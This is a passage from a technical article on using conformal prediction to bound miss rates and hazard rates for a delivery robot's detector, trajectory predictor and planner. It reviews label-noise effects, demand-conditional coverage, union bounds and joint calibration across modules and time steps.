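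Calibrating on failures alone takes more data. If 1% of the robot's 999 calibration frames are failures, the engineers have about ten, and the smallest α they can use is 1/11, or 9%. To guarantee that the alarm catches 99% of failures, they need 99 failures, which means collecting about 9,900 frames. The bound also doesn't limit false alarms, so an alarm that always sounds would satisfy it.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They labelled an image as a failure if the aircraft, starting from where the image was taken, would leave the runway within ten seconds. They trained and calibrated the alarm on three runways, in the morning and at night, and tested it in the evening on those three runways and two new ones. With a recall target of 99.5%, calibration raised average recall from 98.0% to 99.2%, while accuracy fell from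 94.3% to 89.8%. On one new runway, accuracy fell from about 83% to 71%. Recall stayed below the target because the evening images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set brought recall to 99.5%, but accuracy fell further, to 87.3%.

The study also tested an easier way of labelling, which marks an image as a failure whenever the vision network's error exceeds a limit. These labels matched the real failures poorly at every limit tested. Some large errors did no harm because the controller recovered, and some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. An alarm that provably catches 99.5% of large perception errors may therefore catch a much smaller share of runway departures.

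### What the labels refer to

Even the better labels in the taxiing study come from a neural network rather than directly from observed failures. Simulating a million trajectories would have taken about 70 days, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained the network to approximate the set of states that lead off the runway. The guarantee therefore applies to images that the network marks as failures. In general, a coverage guarantee applies to labels produced in the same way as the calibration labels.

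Whether coverage of the recorded labels extends to the true answers depends on how label errors change the scores. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) shows that it does if the true answers score below the threshold at least as often as the recorded labels do. Random errors usually meet this condition because a wrong label tends to fit the model's output badly, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators in 5% of images. With a coverage target of 90%, the sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time.

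The title of their paper is too strong for safety work. In their simulations, which had the same faults in the training and calibration labels, coverage fell below the target when the errors turned the rarest class into the most common one, shifted labels in one direction, or pulled them towards the average. The robot's labels could have all three kinds of fault. Annotators may overlook someone in dark clothes and record an empty pavement, or mark the centre of a person instead of the foot nearest the robot. Labelling software may also propose the detector's own estimate, which the annotator then adjusts too little. If every label ends up halfway between the true position and the estimate, every score is half its correct value, and the disc shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 metres while still covering 99% of the recorded labels.

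Experts sometimes disagree in ways that more labels would not resolve. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions. They calibrated a classifier on the doctors' majority verdicts with a target of 72%, and its coverage of the individual doctors' opinions fell short by 10% on average. This is the reverse of the case in which calibrating on single annotators' labels gave too much coverage of the majority label. Coverage fell short here because a majority vote removes disagreement that remains in the opinions the sets are supposed to cover. They fix this by drawing several labels for each image in proportion to the experts' opinions and calibrating on all of them. The resulting guarantee applies to the experts' opinions, which may differ from the patient's actual condition.

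The robot's trajectory predictor faces the same ambiguity with people at the kerb. Suppose a third of them step out, but annotators who see a single frame always vote for "standing". The set {standing} then covers every label but only two thirds of the outcomes. Instead of sampling opinions, the engineers can do better by recording for a few more seconds and using what the person did as the label, provided the robot behaved during recording as it will in service.

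Objects that the annotators did not label are harder to deal with. If the label scheme has no category for wheelchair users, a frame containing only a wheelchair user counts as empty and has a loss of zero, whatever the detector does. Andéol and colleagues found inconsistent labels in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, where annotators sometimes drew one box around a group and left some of its members unlabelled. For the two railway datasets, the researchers labelled every visible signal by hand, but they chose the video frames by running a detector with a low threshold, so frames in which it found nothing never entered the data. Signals that are hard for any detector to find are therefore probably underrepresented in both datasets.

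The number of false alarms needed to meet a guarantee also depends on what counts as an object. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) limits the share of lung nodules that a detector misses in each scan, so that small nodules count as much as large ones. With a 10% limit, Taylor and colleagues report 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, and 118 with labels on which fewer readers agreed.

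### Testing the repairs

Several methods try to recover the right threshold from faulty labels. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes one for classifiers with a known share β of labels replaced at random. Coverage of the recorded labels is then a mixture:

recorded coverage = (1 − β) × true coverage + β × (average set size / number of classes).

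Suppose β is 4%, the sets contain half of the classes on average, and they cover 97% of the recorded labels. True coverage is then (0.97 − 0.02)/0.96, or 99%. The formula assumes that labeling mistakes are unrelated to the image once the true label is known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes the same assumption. Pedestrian labels violate it because annotators mainly miss people where the image is dark or something hides them. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label errors can raise or lower coverage, and its practical corrections also require assumptions about the errors.

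If the engineers know only that the errors change the distribution of labels by at most ε, they can aim for a miscoverage of about α − ε. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that this kind of correction is very useful, because ε is hard to estimate. It also works only when ε is small. With 999 examples the target miscoverage cannot go below 0.1%, so a 1% guarantee allows an ε of at most about 0.9%.

Errors in position labels have a simpler fix, similar to one in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024). If every label lies within 0.1 metres of the truth, enlarging the disc from 0.6 to 0.7 metres restores the guarantee, whatever pattern the errors follow. If a share δ of the labels is off by more than that, miscoverage rises by at most δ. Showing with 95% confidence that δ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks against an accurate instrument, such as a laser scanner, and none of them may find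 a label off by more than 0.1 metres. The engineers would do better to measure 999 fresh frames with the scanner and calibrate on those. Both approaches miss people who have no label at all, so somebody must first search the raw recordings for them.

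## Turning miscoverage per input into a hazard rate

With a suitable score and accurate labels, the detector's coverage guarantee limits its misses per frame. The robot's hazard claim counts collisions per trip. Demands connect the two:

hazard rate = demands per hour × P(miss | demand) × P(harm | miss and demand) + rate of hazards without a miss.

Here P(miss | demand) is the share of demands in which the detector misses, and P(harm | miss and demand) is the share of those misses that end in a collision.

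For the robot, a demand is an encounter with a person whom it will hit unless it brakes. Suppose someone is in its path in 1 of every 500 frames, and an encounter lasts 20 frames on average. A trip of 1,000 frames then has two such frames on average, so there is one encounter every ten trips, or 3.6 per hour of driving. If the robot is allowed to hit someone on at most one trip in 100,000, it can do so in at most one encounter in 10,000.

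The engineers must also decide which frame of an encounter to count. A good choice is the last-chance frame, the last one in which braking still prevents the collision. If the prediction set covers the person in that frame, the robot brakes in time. Otherwise, the robot hits the person only if it was not already braking.

### Where each factor comes from

The engineers can count demands in recordings of trips, using a laser scanner or human reviewers. If they relied on the detector for the count, they would leave out the people it missed.

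The count also depends on how the robot drives. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give a template for arguing that a perception module is safe enough for an automated car. They expect that replacing the module will not change how often the car meets dangerous situations, unless its driving policy allows for the module's weaknesses. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that how often the car meets them must depend on the automated system, and they criticize an earlier risk model for taking this rate from human drivers on a prescribed route. Putze and colleagues are right about the robot, because a detector that reports people sooner makes it slow down sooner, so fewer people come within braking distance.

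Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the share of misses that cause harm by simulating randomly chosen dangerous situations, injecting misses and counting the crashes. Engineers without a good simulator can set this share to 1, which is safe but pessimistic.

Hazards can also arise without a miss, for example from worn brakes, mistakes by the trajectory predictor, or cyclists who ride into the robot after it stops needlessly. Salay and colleagues add a residual term for situations that the hazard analysis overlooked. They suggest basing it on a catalogue of scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But the 0.6% is a share of human drivers' crashes rather than a crash rate, and automated vehicles may crash in situations that people handle easily.

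### What marginal coverage implies about demands

A coverage guarantee seems to supply P(miss | demand), but it limits misses over all frames. Every miss during a demand is also a miss, so P(miss and demand) is at most α. Dividing by the probability of a demand gives

P(miss | demand) ≤ α / P(demand).

Frames with someone in the robot's path make up 0.2% of all frames, so the bound on their miss rate is 0.01/0.002 = 5. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A better proof would not help, because a detector that missed everyone in the path and covered everyone else would miss only 0.2% of frames, well within the 1% allowance.

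To lower the bound to 1%, the engineers would need α = 0.00002 and at least 49,999 calibration frames. With exactly 49,999 frames, the threshold is the largest score. A person the detector does not report has an infinite score, so one such frame in the calibration set would make every prediction set infinite. Last-chance frames are even rarer, at one in 10,000, so their bound at α = 1% is 100.

The guarantee does not imply that a detector that misses 1% of frames also misses 1% of demands. People in the path are close and look large, which should help the detector, but they may also be partly outside the camera's view. Only data from demands can show which effect is stronger.

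### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

A method that guaranteed 99% coverage at every input would guarantee it for demands too. But Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no such method gives useful sets for continuous inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) recounts these results.

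The reason is that finite data cannot rule out a sudden change at one point. Suppose that, for a particular image, the method usually leaves some position out of its set. Suppose also that a second world differs only for images extremely close to this one, where the person always stands at the omitted position. If that neighbourhood is small enough, the 999 calibration frames will almost certainly include nothing from it. The method then sees the same data in both worlds and returns the same set, which misses the person in the second. To keep its guarantee in every such world, the method must include each possible position with at least 99% probability, so the expected size of the set is infinite.

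The obstacle disappears if the data change smoothly from one input to the next, but coverage at each input then holds only in the limit of infinite data. The engineers would also have to defend the smoothness assumption for camera images, where one raindrop can change a detection.

Barber and colleagues asked whether prediction sets can achieve a weaker goal, coverage of 1 − α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the total. Calibrating to a marginal miscoverage of αδ achieves this, by the same division as above. They proved that no method does much better for numerical answers and continuous inputs. At α = 1%, their bound implies that the sets must be on average at least 99% as large as the smallest sets with marginal miscoverage αδ. With δ = 1/500, αδ is again 0.00002.

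Restricting the groups to inputs that resemble each other helps only when inputs have few dimensions. If a group can be any ball of inputs around a centre, the same limit applies once the inputs have more than twice as many dimensions as there are calibration examples. With 999 calibration frames, a greyscale image of 45 by 45 pixels has enough dimensions for the limit to apply. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports later proofs of similar limits for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

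### Calibrating on demands

These results still allow coverage guarantees for a few groups that the engineers fix in advance. Group-conditional calibration, like class-conditional calibration, sets a separate threshold for each group from that group's examples, so each group has coverage of 1 − α. If an input belongs to several groups, such as dusk and rain, Barber and colleagues use the largest of those groups' thresholds.

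The group that matters most here is the last-chance frames. Unlike dusk or rain, it depends on where the person really is, which the robot does not know while driving. The simplest solution is to calibrate on last-chance frames and use the resulting threshold everywhere, which gives

P(miss | demand) ≤ α

but enlarges every disc. The robot can instead apply this threshold only to candidate positions that would make the current frame a last chance, meaning the strip of its path just beyond the stopping distance. If the threshold for that strip is 0.9 metres and the ordinary one is 0.6, the prediction set is the old disc plus any part of the strip within 0.9 metres of the estimate. The bound still holds, because in a last-chance frame the true position lies in the strip.

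This requires more data, as does calibrating on failures alone. For α = 1%, calibration needs at least 99 examples, and each must be an encounter, so collecting them takes about 990 trips. One calibration in twenty would still produce a detector that misses in more than 3% of demands. Being 95% confident that the deployed detector misses in at most 1% of demands requires 299 encounters. A separate guarantee for dusk, when a tenth of encounters occur, would require ten times as many trips.

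If every miss led to a collision, a 1% miss rate would mean one collision in 100 encounters, or one in 1,000 trips. Unlike the bound of 5, this figure is informative, but it is 100 times too high to support the hazard claim. Lowering α to 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 encounters for calibration. Collecting them would take about 100,000 trips, as many as calibrating on whole trips would. Calibrating on encounters saves effort only if the engineers can stage them, for example by moving dummies into the robot's path on a test track. They must then argue that staged encounters are exchangeable with real ones.

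### From detector errors to crash rates

Three methods published between 2020 and 2022 use ordinary test statistics instead of prediction sets to link a component's errors to the safety of a vehicle. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) presents the simplest. Its example is a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and must brake for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions equals the expected number of objects times the probability of hitting one. The car hits an object only if every distance estimate in the braking zone is too long. That probability is at most the error rate of any single estimate, regardless of how the errors depend on each other.

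This gives a sufficient condition for safety. If the car meets less than one object per 100 km, and the chosen distance estimate is too long in less than one of 1,000 approaches, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 km. The two rates can come from different sources, such as road statistics and laboratory tests. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate how much data is needed to show that there is less than one object per 1,000 km and less than one overestimate per 1,000 approaches, which together limit collisions to one per million km. If the true rates are half those limits, about 16,000 perception samples and 26,500 km of road data would usually be enough for 90% confidence. Showing the same collision limit by driving alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

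They also derived a necessary condition for safety. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the most favourable plausible case is independence, in which the chance of failing on every estimate is the product of the error rates. If even this product gives too many collisions, the car is unsafe. The two conditions can give very different bounds. With three estimates and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, the probability of a collision per object is between one in a billion and one in 1,000, and only evidence about how errors cluster can narrow the range. The example also treats needless braking as harmless, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

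Salay and colleagues worked through a more realistic case, a car that uses a laser-based detector to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row. Using physical analysis and simulation, they found that braking must then stop for another five frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames during an approach of up to 55 frames.

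The detector missed the vehicle in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With 99% confidence margins, these rates became 6.7% and 11.0%. Treating misses as independent, Salay and colleagues obtained these limits on the chance of 14 or more misses:

| Scene | Share of scenes, at most | Chance of 14 or more misses | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 0.00115% | 0.0011% |
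| Crowded | 4.3% | 0.206% | 0.0089% |

Although the detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, they contribute almost 90% of the total because there are only 67 such frames, which leaves a wide margin of error. Here again, each group needs enough data of its own. Salay and colleagues assumed that the car makes one such approach every 500 metres, so that an approach ends in 0.22% of frames, and that 14 misses always cause a crash. Their limit is 2.2 crashes per ten million frames, or about one per 126 hours at ten frames a second.

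Even this assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, which Salay and colleagues say is not true for unusual cars. If the detector missed a given car either in every frame or in none, the same miss rates would allow a crash in about 7% of approaches, 700 times as many as with independent misses.

The third method concerns the mix of inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier errs on a random input in service. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and compute

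error probability = sum over cells of (probability of the cell × error rate within it).

The cell probabilities form the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, the average error rate over cells was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% when weighted by these probabilities, because errors clustered in cells where inputs were common.

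An operational profile lets engineers update an error rate when conditions change. If all the detector's misses fall at dusk, its miss rate rises from 1% to 4% when evening work raises the share of dusk frames from 10% to 40%. But this rate is still a weighted average over all inputs, so engineers must restrict it to demands before using it in a hazard claim. Dong and colleagues say that only safety-related errors should count. Their method also assumes that the data represent the operational profile and that the estimates for different cells are independent, though they concede that independence is hard to justify.

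Later work refined this approach. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) also multiplies exposure by the probability of hazardous behaviour, and it suggests a separate crash-rate limit for each severity class. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from a driving system's design limitations, never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and risk depend on that term. They proposed definitions that would make the factors measurable. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a network of conditional probabilities for weather, light and speed to update confidence in a parking system's object detector while the car drives. This could reveal that an average miss rate no longer applies, but the resulting confidence score still has to be converted into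 a hazard rate.

### When misses are harmless

If most misses do no harm and the containment argument holds, miscoverage overstates the total risk. This does not follow if the planner ignores part of the set.

To claim a lower hazard rate on these grounds, the engineers must measure P(harm | miss and demand) on misses that occur during demands. Suppose the detector misses ten frames per trip and the robot hits someone on one trip in 10,000. Only one miss in 100,000 then leads to a collision, mainly because few misses happen when someone is in the way. Multiplying this fraction by the rate of demands would count the rarity of demands twice. With 0.1 encounters per trip and a miss in 1% of them, the estimate would be one collision in 100 million trips, which is 10,000 times too low. The correct factor is the share of misses during encounters that end in a collision, which is 10%.

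To meet the hazard claim with a 1% miss rate, the robot must collide after at most 1% of its misses during demands, even if nothing else ever goes wrong. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 such misses without a collision. Collecting them on the street would take about 299,000 trips, roughly the number of collision-free trips needed to support the hazard claim directly.

The engineers therefore have to inject misses that last as long as real ones, either in simulation or on a test track. The tracker in Salay and colleagues' study makes a single missed frame harmless, but 14 missed frames in a row can cause a crash. A test that removed random single frames would find almost no harm, even if the real detector misses people for 40 frames at a time in low sun.

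## Adding up miscoverage across modules and time steps

Calculating a hazard rate from demands requires data on encounters, which are rare. The containment argument instead requires an upper bound on P(M), the probability that some prediction set misses the truth at some moment in the trip. If the bound is low enough, the engineers don't need to know how often people get in the robot's way. The disadvantage is that the bound must cover every frame, including the many in which a miss would hurt nobody.

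The calculations below use only the detector and the trajectory predictor. The stopping distance is one of the other assumptions in A, as in the containment proof.

### The union bound as an expected count

Let N be the number of misses in a trip, added up over both modules and all 1,000 frames. Whenever a miss occurs, N is at least 1, so the probability of a miss cannot exceed the average of N. Averages add up regardless of how the misses depend on each other, which gives the union bound:

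P(M) ≤ average of N = sum of the miss probabilities over modules and frames.

For two modules with miscoverage of up to 1% each over a 1,000-frame trip, the sum is 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20. This is uninformative as a limit on the probability of a miss, which can't exceed 1, but it does mean that the robot may average up to 20 misses per trip.

The two coverage guarantees alone cannot give a useful limit on the chance of a miss during a trip, because 99% coverage per frame is consistent with very different outcomes. If all misses were independent, only about 2 trips in a billion would have no misses, since 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000000002. If both modules missed in every frame of one trip in a hundred and never otherwise, 99% of trips would have no misses. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) measures how errors at different steps depend on each other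 to get a tighter bound.

### Splitting an error budget

The engineers can also use the union bound in reverse. They start from a limit δ for the whole trip and divide it among modules and frames. Statisticians call the equal split the Bonferroni correction. For a limit of 1% per trip, it gives

α = 0.01 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.000005.

The floor on α then requires at least 199,999 calibration examples for each module. Collecting them takes about 5,600 hours of driving if every example comes from a different trip. The same calculation gives 200 million examples for the robot's hazard claim of one in 100,000.

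The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to the total. The two modules together may miss in 0.00001 of frames. Labels for the predictor are cheaper, so the engineers could allow the detector 0.000008 and the predictor 0.000002, which takes 124,999 and 499,999 examples respectively. They could instead give a larger share to the module whose rare errors are largest, because a larger share shrinks that module's sets the most. Either way, they must fix the split before they look at the scores that set the thresholds. Otherwise they could pick whichever split looks best on those scores.

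*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides the allowed miscoverage between the two parts of a question-answering system. A retriever picks passages from a collection of documents, and a language model answers the question from a passage. The retriever's set contains the relevant passage with probability at least 1 − α₁. Given that passage, the language model's set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α₂. The system runs the language model on every passage in the retriever's set and pools the answers, so the pool contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂. The argument would fail if the system used only the top passage, just as it would if only the centre of the detector's disc were used.

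To choose α₁ and α₂, the researchers tried many splits on 300 questions and calibrated the best one on another 300. The answer sets were 16.2% smaller on average than those of a simplified version of the method. However, the researchers kept only questions for which the retriever ranked the relevant passage in its top 20 and the model found a correct answer within 30 attempts, so the coverage figure doesn't include the other questions.

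The union bound is exact when failures cannot coincide. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chains of language models, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question on if its confidence is low. The chain accepts at most one model's answer to each question, so the probability of accepting a wrong answer is the sum of the models' contributions. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the error budget, the share of all questions the chain may get wrong. On three benchmarks, splitting this budget unequally, based on cost, gave 11% to 47% more accuracy per unit of cost than splitting it equally. The guarantee was weak, because the budget allowed wrong answers to 45% of questions.

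For physical systems, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* measures each subsystem's share by the number of parameters fitted to data. Each test run is a whole sequence of time steps, so only the subsystems add up. If the subsystems have p₁, p₂ and so on parameters, all fitted on n runs, the expected coverage of the combined model is at least

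1 − (p₁ + p₂ + …)/(n + 1).

With 5 and 15 parameters and 999 runs, the bound is 98%. A single model with 20 parameters would have the same bound but usually smaller sets. The bound also holds for feedback loops if each subsystem's test runs are exchangeable with its runs in the complete system.

### A controller with a budget for each time step

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) built an error budget into a controller that steers a vehicle among pedestrians. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at each future time step. The score for a step is the largest prediction error in metres over all pedestrians.

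One approach is to calibrate on whole recorded trajectories and compute a separate threshold for each time step. The trajectories must be exchangeable, but the steps within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way. For a mission of T steps, each threshold allows a miscoverage of δ/T. By the union bound, the errors of all predictions made at the start stay within their thresholds with probability at least 1 − δ. The same guarantee holds for all the one-step-ahead predictions made during the mission.

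The controller needs a rule that converts these thresholds into distances to keep. Write x for the vehicle's position, y for the pedestrians' positions, and c(x, y) ≥ 0 for the safety constraint. For example, c could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus half a metre. Lindemann and colleagues assume that c is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most L when the pedestrians' positions change by one metre. For a distance, L is 1. The controller accepts a plan only if, at each step it looks ahead,

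c(x, predicted y) ≥ L × threshold.

If the true positions are within the threshold of the predicted ones, the true value of c is at most L × threshold below the planned value, so it is still at least zero. In the example, the vehicle plans to stay half a metre plus the threshold away from every predicted position.

One theorem shows that if the vehicle makes a single plan at the start and follows it to the end, it satisfies the constraint throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem gives the same bound if the vehicle makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first move of each. The second proof uses only one-step-ahead predictions, which are much more accurate than longer-range ones, so the vehicle can take a more direct path. In a simulation with three pedestrians, replanning lowered the average penalty for a trip, which measured speed and distance, from 414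 to 367.

Both theorems assume that a plan satisfying the constraint exists whenever the controller looks for one. Lindemann and colleagues consider this reasonable if predictions change little from one step to the next, but they do not prove it. When people surround the robot, there may be no such plan. The robot's engineers would have to include that event in A and add its probability to the bound.

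The theorems also assume that the vehicle's movements do not change the distribution of pedestrians' paths. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true for a cautious car but concede that it can fail when a robot comes too close to someone. A delivery robot on a pavement is close to people most of the time, and some of them will step aside or stop to look at it, so closed-loop shift is a serious problem for this method.

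In the simulation with three pedestrians, the mission had 20 steps and δ was 5%, so each step had a budget of 0.25%. All the predictions made at the start stayed within their thresholds in 498 of 500 test trajectories. That is 99.6%, well above the 95% target, so the vehicle kept more distance than it needed to.

The second test used a driving simulator in which a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. It departed from the theorem in several ways. The run had 60 steps, but the researchers set the budget for 30, which doubles the bound from 5% to 10%. They had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, so a budget for 60 steps would have meant using the largest recorded error at each step. They also replaced the thresholds for different moments with the smallest one and let the controller relax the constraint when no plan satisfied it.

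The car violated the constraint in one of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem no longer applies after these changes, although they write that the result confirms it. The result is better treated as a direct measurement of the violation rate, which is below about 4.7% for such runs, with 95% confidence. The pedestrians also appear to have followed prerecorded paths, in which case the runs did not test how pedestrians react to the car.

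For the delivery robot, 1,000 steps and a limit of 1% would require 99,999 recorded trips for the trajectory predictor alone. Some designs therefore give a guarantee only for each individual step. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, takes this approach and notes that a guarantee over the whole planning horizon would require a smaller α per step and larger safety distances.

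### Spending the budget along a path

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo et al., 2025) lets the planner allocate the miscoverage budget across time steps. For each location and time, the planner computes the share of calibration trajectories whose prediction error was smaller than the distance from that location to the nearest predicted obstacle. This share is the confidence that the location is safe at that time. The probability of a violation along a path is then at most the sum of (1 − confidence) over its time steps. For example, a path with 20 steps at 99.9% confidence and two steps through a narrow gap at 99% has a bound of 2% + 2% = 4%.

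The theorem assumes that each confidence level holds in the situations where the planner uses it. This is safe if the engineers fix the level for each time step in advance, because the thresholds then limit the obstacle prediction errors whatever path the robot takes. It can fail if the planner picks the level after seeing the scene. Suppose a tenth of scenes are crowded and the largest tenth of prediction errors all occur in them. If the planner accepts 90% confidence in crowded scenes because no higher level is available there, the prediction error exceeds the threshold in every crowded scene. The sets then miss in all of these scenes, although the bound assumes a 10% miss rate.

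Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply budgets to a system whose physics is unknown. They train a neural network to predict the system's next state, then predict the whole trajectory from a given starting state. Conformal prediction puts a region around each predicted state. If no region touches an unsafe state, the starting state counts as verified.

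Their theorem combines three sources of uncertainty:

probability of a safe trajectory ≥ (share of starting states verified − sampling margin) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that the sampling margin is too small. They used α = 10%, δ = 5% and 2,000 sampled starting states, for which the margin is 3 percentage points. Even if all 2,000 pass, the formula proves only that 83% of trajectories are safe.

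The theorem also assumes that the regions have 90% coverage from every starting state, which ordinary calibration does not provide. Adding the failure probabilities requires only marginal coverage. An unsafe trajectory requires either an unverified starting state or a miss, so its probability is at most 3% + 10% = 13% in the best case.

### One score per trip

The union bound wastes data because it calibrates each frame as if the rest of the trip did not exist. The engineers can instead give each trip a single score, the largest weighted score over all modules k and frames t:

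S = max over k and t of (wₖₜ × sₖₜ).

At least one set in the trip misses the truth exactly when S is above the threshold, so ordinary split conformal prediction on S bounds P(M) directly. The trips have to be exchangeable, but the frames within a trip can depend on each other in any way.

A limit of 1% per trip now requires at least 99 calibration trips (less than three hours of driving) instead of 199,999. The number of labels falls by less, because all 99,000 frames must be labeled with true positions. The sets are still large because the threshold is the largest of the 99 trip scores, and therefore the largest of 198,000 individual weighted scores.

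Missed detections of people are a bigger problem here than before, because a miss in a single frame now spoils the score of a whole trip. If the planner keeps braking for a tracked person through short gaps in detection, the engineers can define the score to ignore gaps of a few frames.

With 99 calibration trips, there is also a 37% chance that the deployed robot has a miss on more than 1% of its trips. As with encounters, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% requires 299 calibration trips.

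Even then, 1% per trip is a high rate. The robot makes 36 trips per hour of driving, so it could average up to 0.36 failed trips (trips with a miss) per hour, or one every 2.8 hours. Without evidence that misses are harmless, each failed trip has to count as a collision, and 1% is 1,000 times the robot's limit.

#### Why the weights matter

Prediction errors usually grow with time. If all weights are equal, the errors at the end of the prediction horizon determine S, and the regions for the next tenth of a second become as large as those for several seconds ahead. Modules with different typical errors cause the same problem. Suppose the detector is usually within 0.6 metres and the predictor within 2 metres. If the engineers divide each module's score by its typical error and the threshold on S is 2, the detector's disc has a radius of 1.2 metres and the predictor's region a radius of 4 metres.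 With equal weights, both regions would have the larger radius.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights that minimise the threshold on one part of the calibration data, subject to the weights adding up to 1. They then compute the actual threshold on the other part, so the guarantee holds even if the weights are poor.

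They compared the single score with a union bound over the time steps, at a target of 95% coverage for the whole trajectory. For simulated pedestrians predicted over 20 steps, average coverage was 95.6% with the single score and 99.5% with the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The single score also gave smaller regions, especially for the pedestrians. With about 650 calibration trajectories and only 0.25% miscoverage allowed per step, the union bound had to use the largest recorded error at every step, and the pedestrian data contained some very large errors.

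The single score did not consistently outperform the union bound in Ma and colleagues' control tasks. The two methods mostly verified the same level of safety, and the union bound did better in one drone task. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the best weights being nearly equal, which they take to correspond to the union bound. That cannot be the full explanation, because even with equal weights the single score uses the 90% quantile of the largest error, while the union bound uses a much higher quantile of each step's error. The regions may have been far enough from the unsafe states that their exact size did not matter.

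#### Plans that the robot chooses itself

Methods that predict the robot's own motion now use the single score too. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the gap between the trajectory a simplified model predicts and the one the robot follows. The planner then keeps that much extra distance from obstacles.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) scores each trajectory by its largest normalised error and points out that the resulting guarantee does not hold for all candidate plans at once. A planner that compares 100 candidates and picks the one that looks safest tends to pick a plan whose danger the model has underestimated. This problem does not arise with pedestrians who do not react, because the error in predicting them is the same for every plan.

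Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, solve this by calibrating after the choice. Their planner selects a trajectory and predicts its clearance, the smallest gap to any other vehicle over the next four seconds. Each drive's score is the largest value of predicted minus actual clearance in that drive. Subtracting the threshold calibrated from these scores from each prediction gives a lower limit on clearance that, with a chosen probability, holds for every selected trajectory in a new drive. The planner must stay the same after calibration.

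At the 90% level, the method subtracted 1.43 metres when the planner considered one predicted future, and 0.03 metres when it averaged over the worst of many sampled futures. The share of trajectories with a certified clearance of at least zero rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. Coverage was between 93.3% and 96.7%. The experiment did not test the maximum over a drive, because each of the 300 recorded drives contributed only one trajectory.

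All of these scores are computed only at discrete time steps, and a person can move between two frames. The containment proof for the robot allows for this with its margin of 0.15 metres per frame, but it assumes that the person stands still. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) uses calibration trajectories observed only at random times to construct regions that hold at every moment.

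### Joint calibration of a text pipeline

In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) applies the maximum score to software that processes text in three stages. The first finds names in news sentences, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns it a type such as person or organisation. Kotte compared calibrating the stages separately at the full α, calibrating them with the Bonferroni correction, and calibrating them jointly with an unweighted maximum score. The table shows how often all three stages were covered with 1,000 calibration sentences.

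| Target | Separate | Bonferroni | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte emphasises the 90% row, where joint calibration has the highest coverage and separate calibration falls short. Three details of the study weaken this conclusion.

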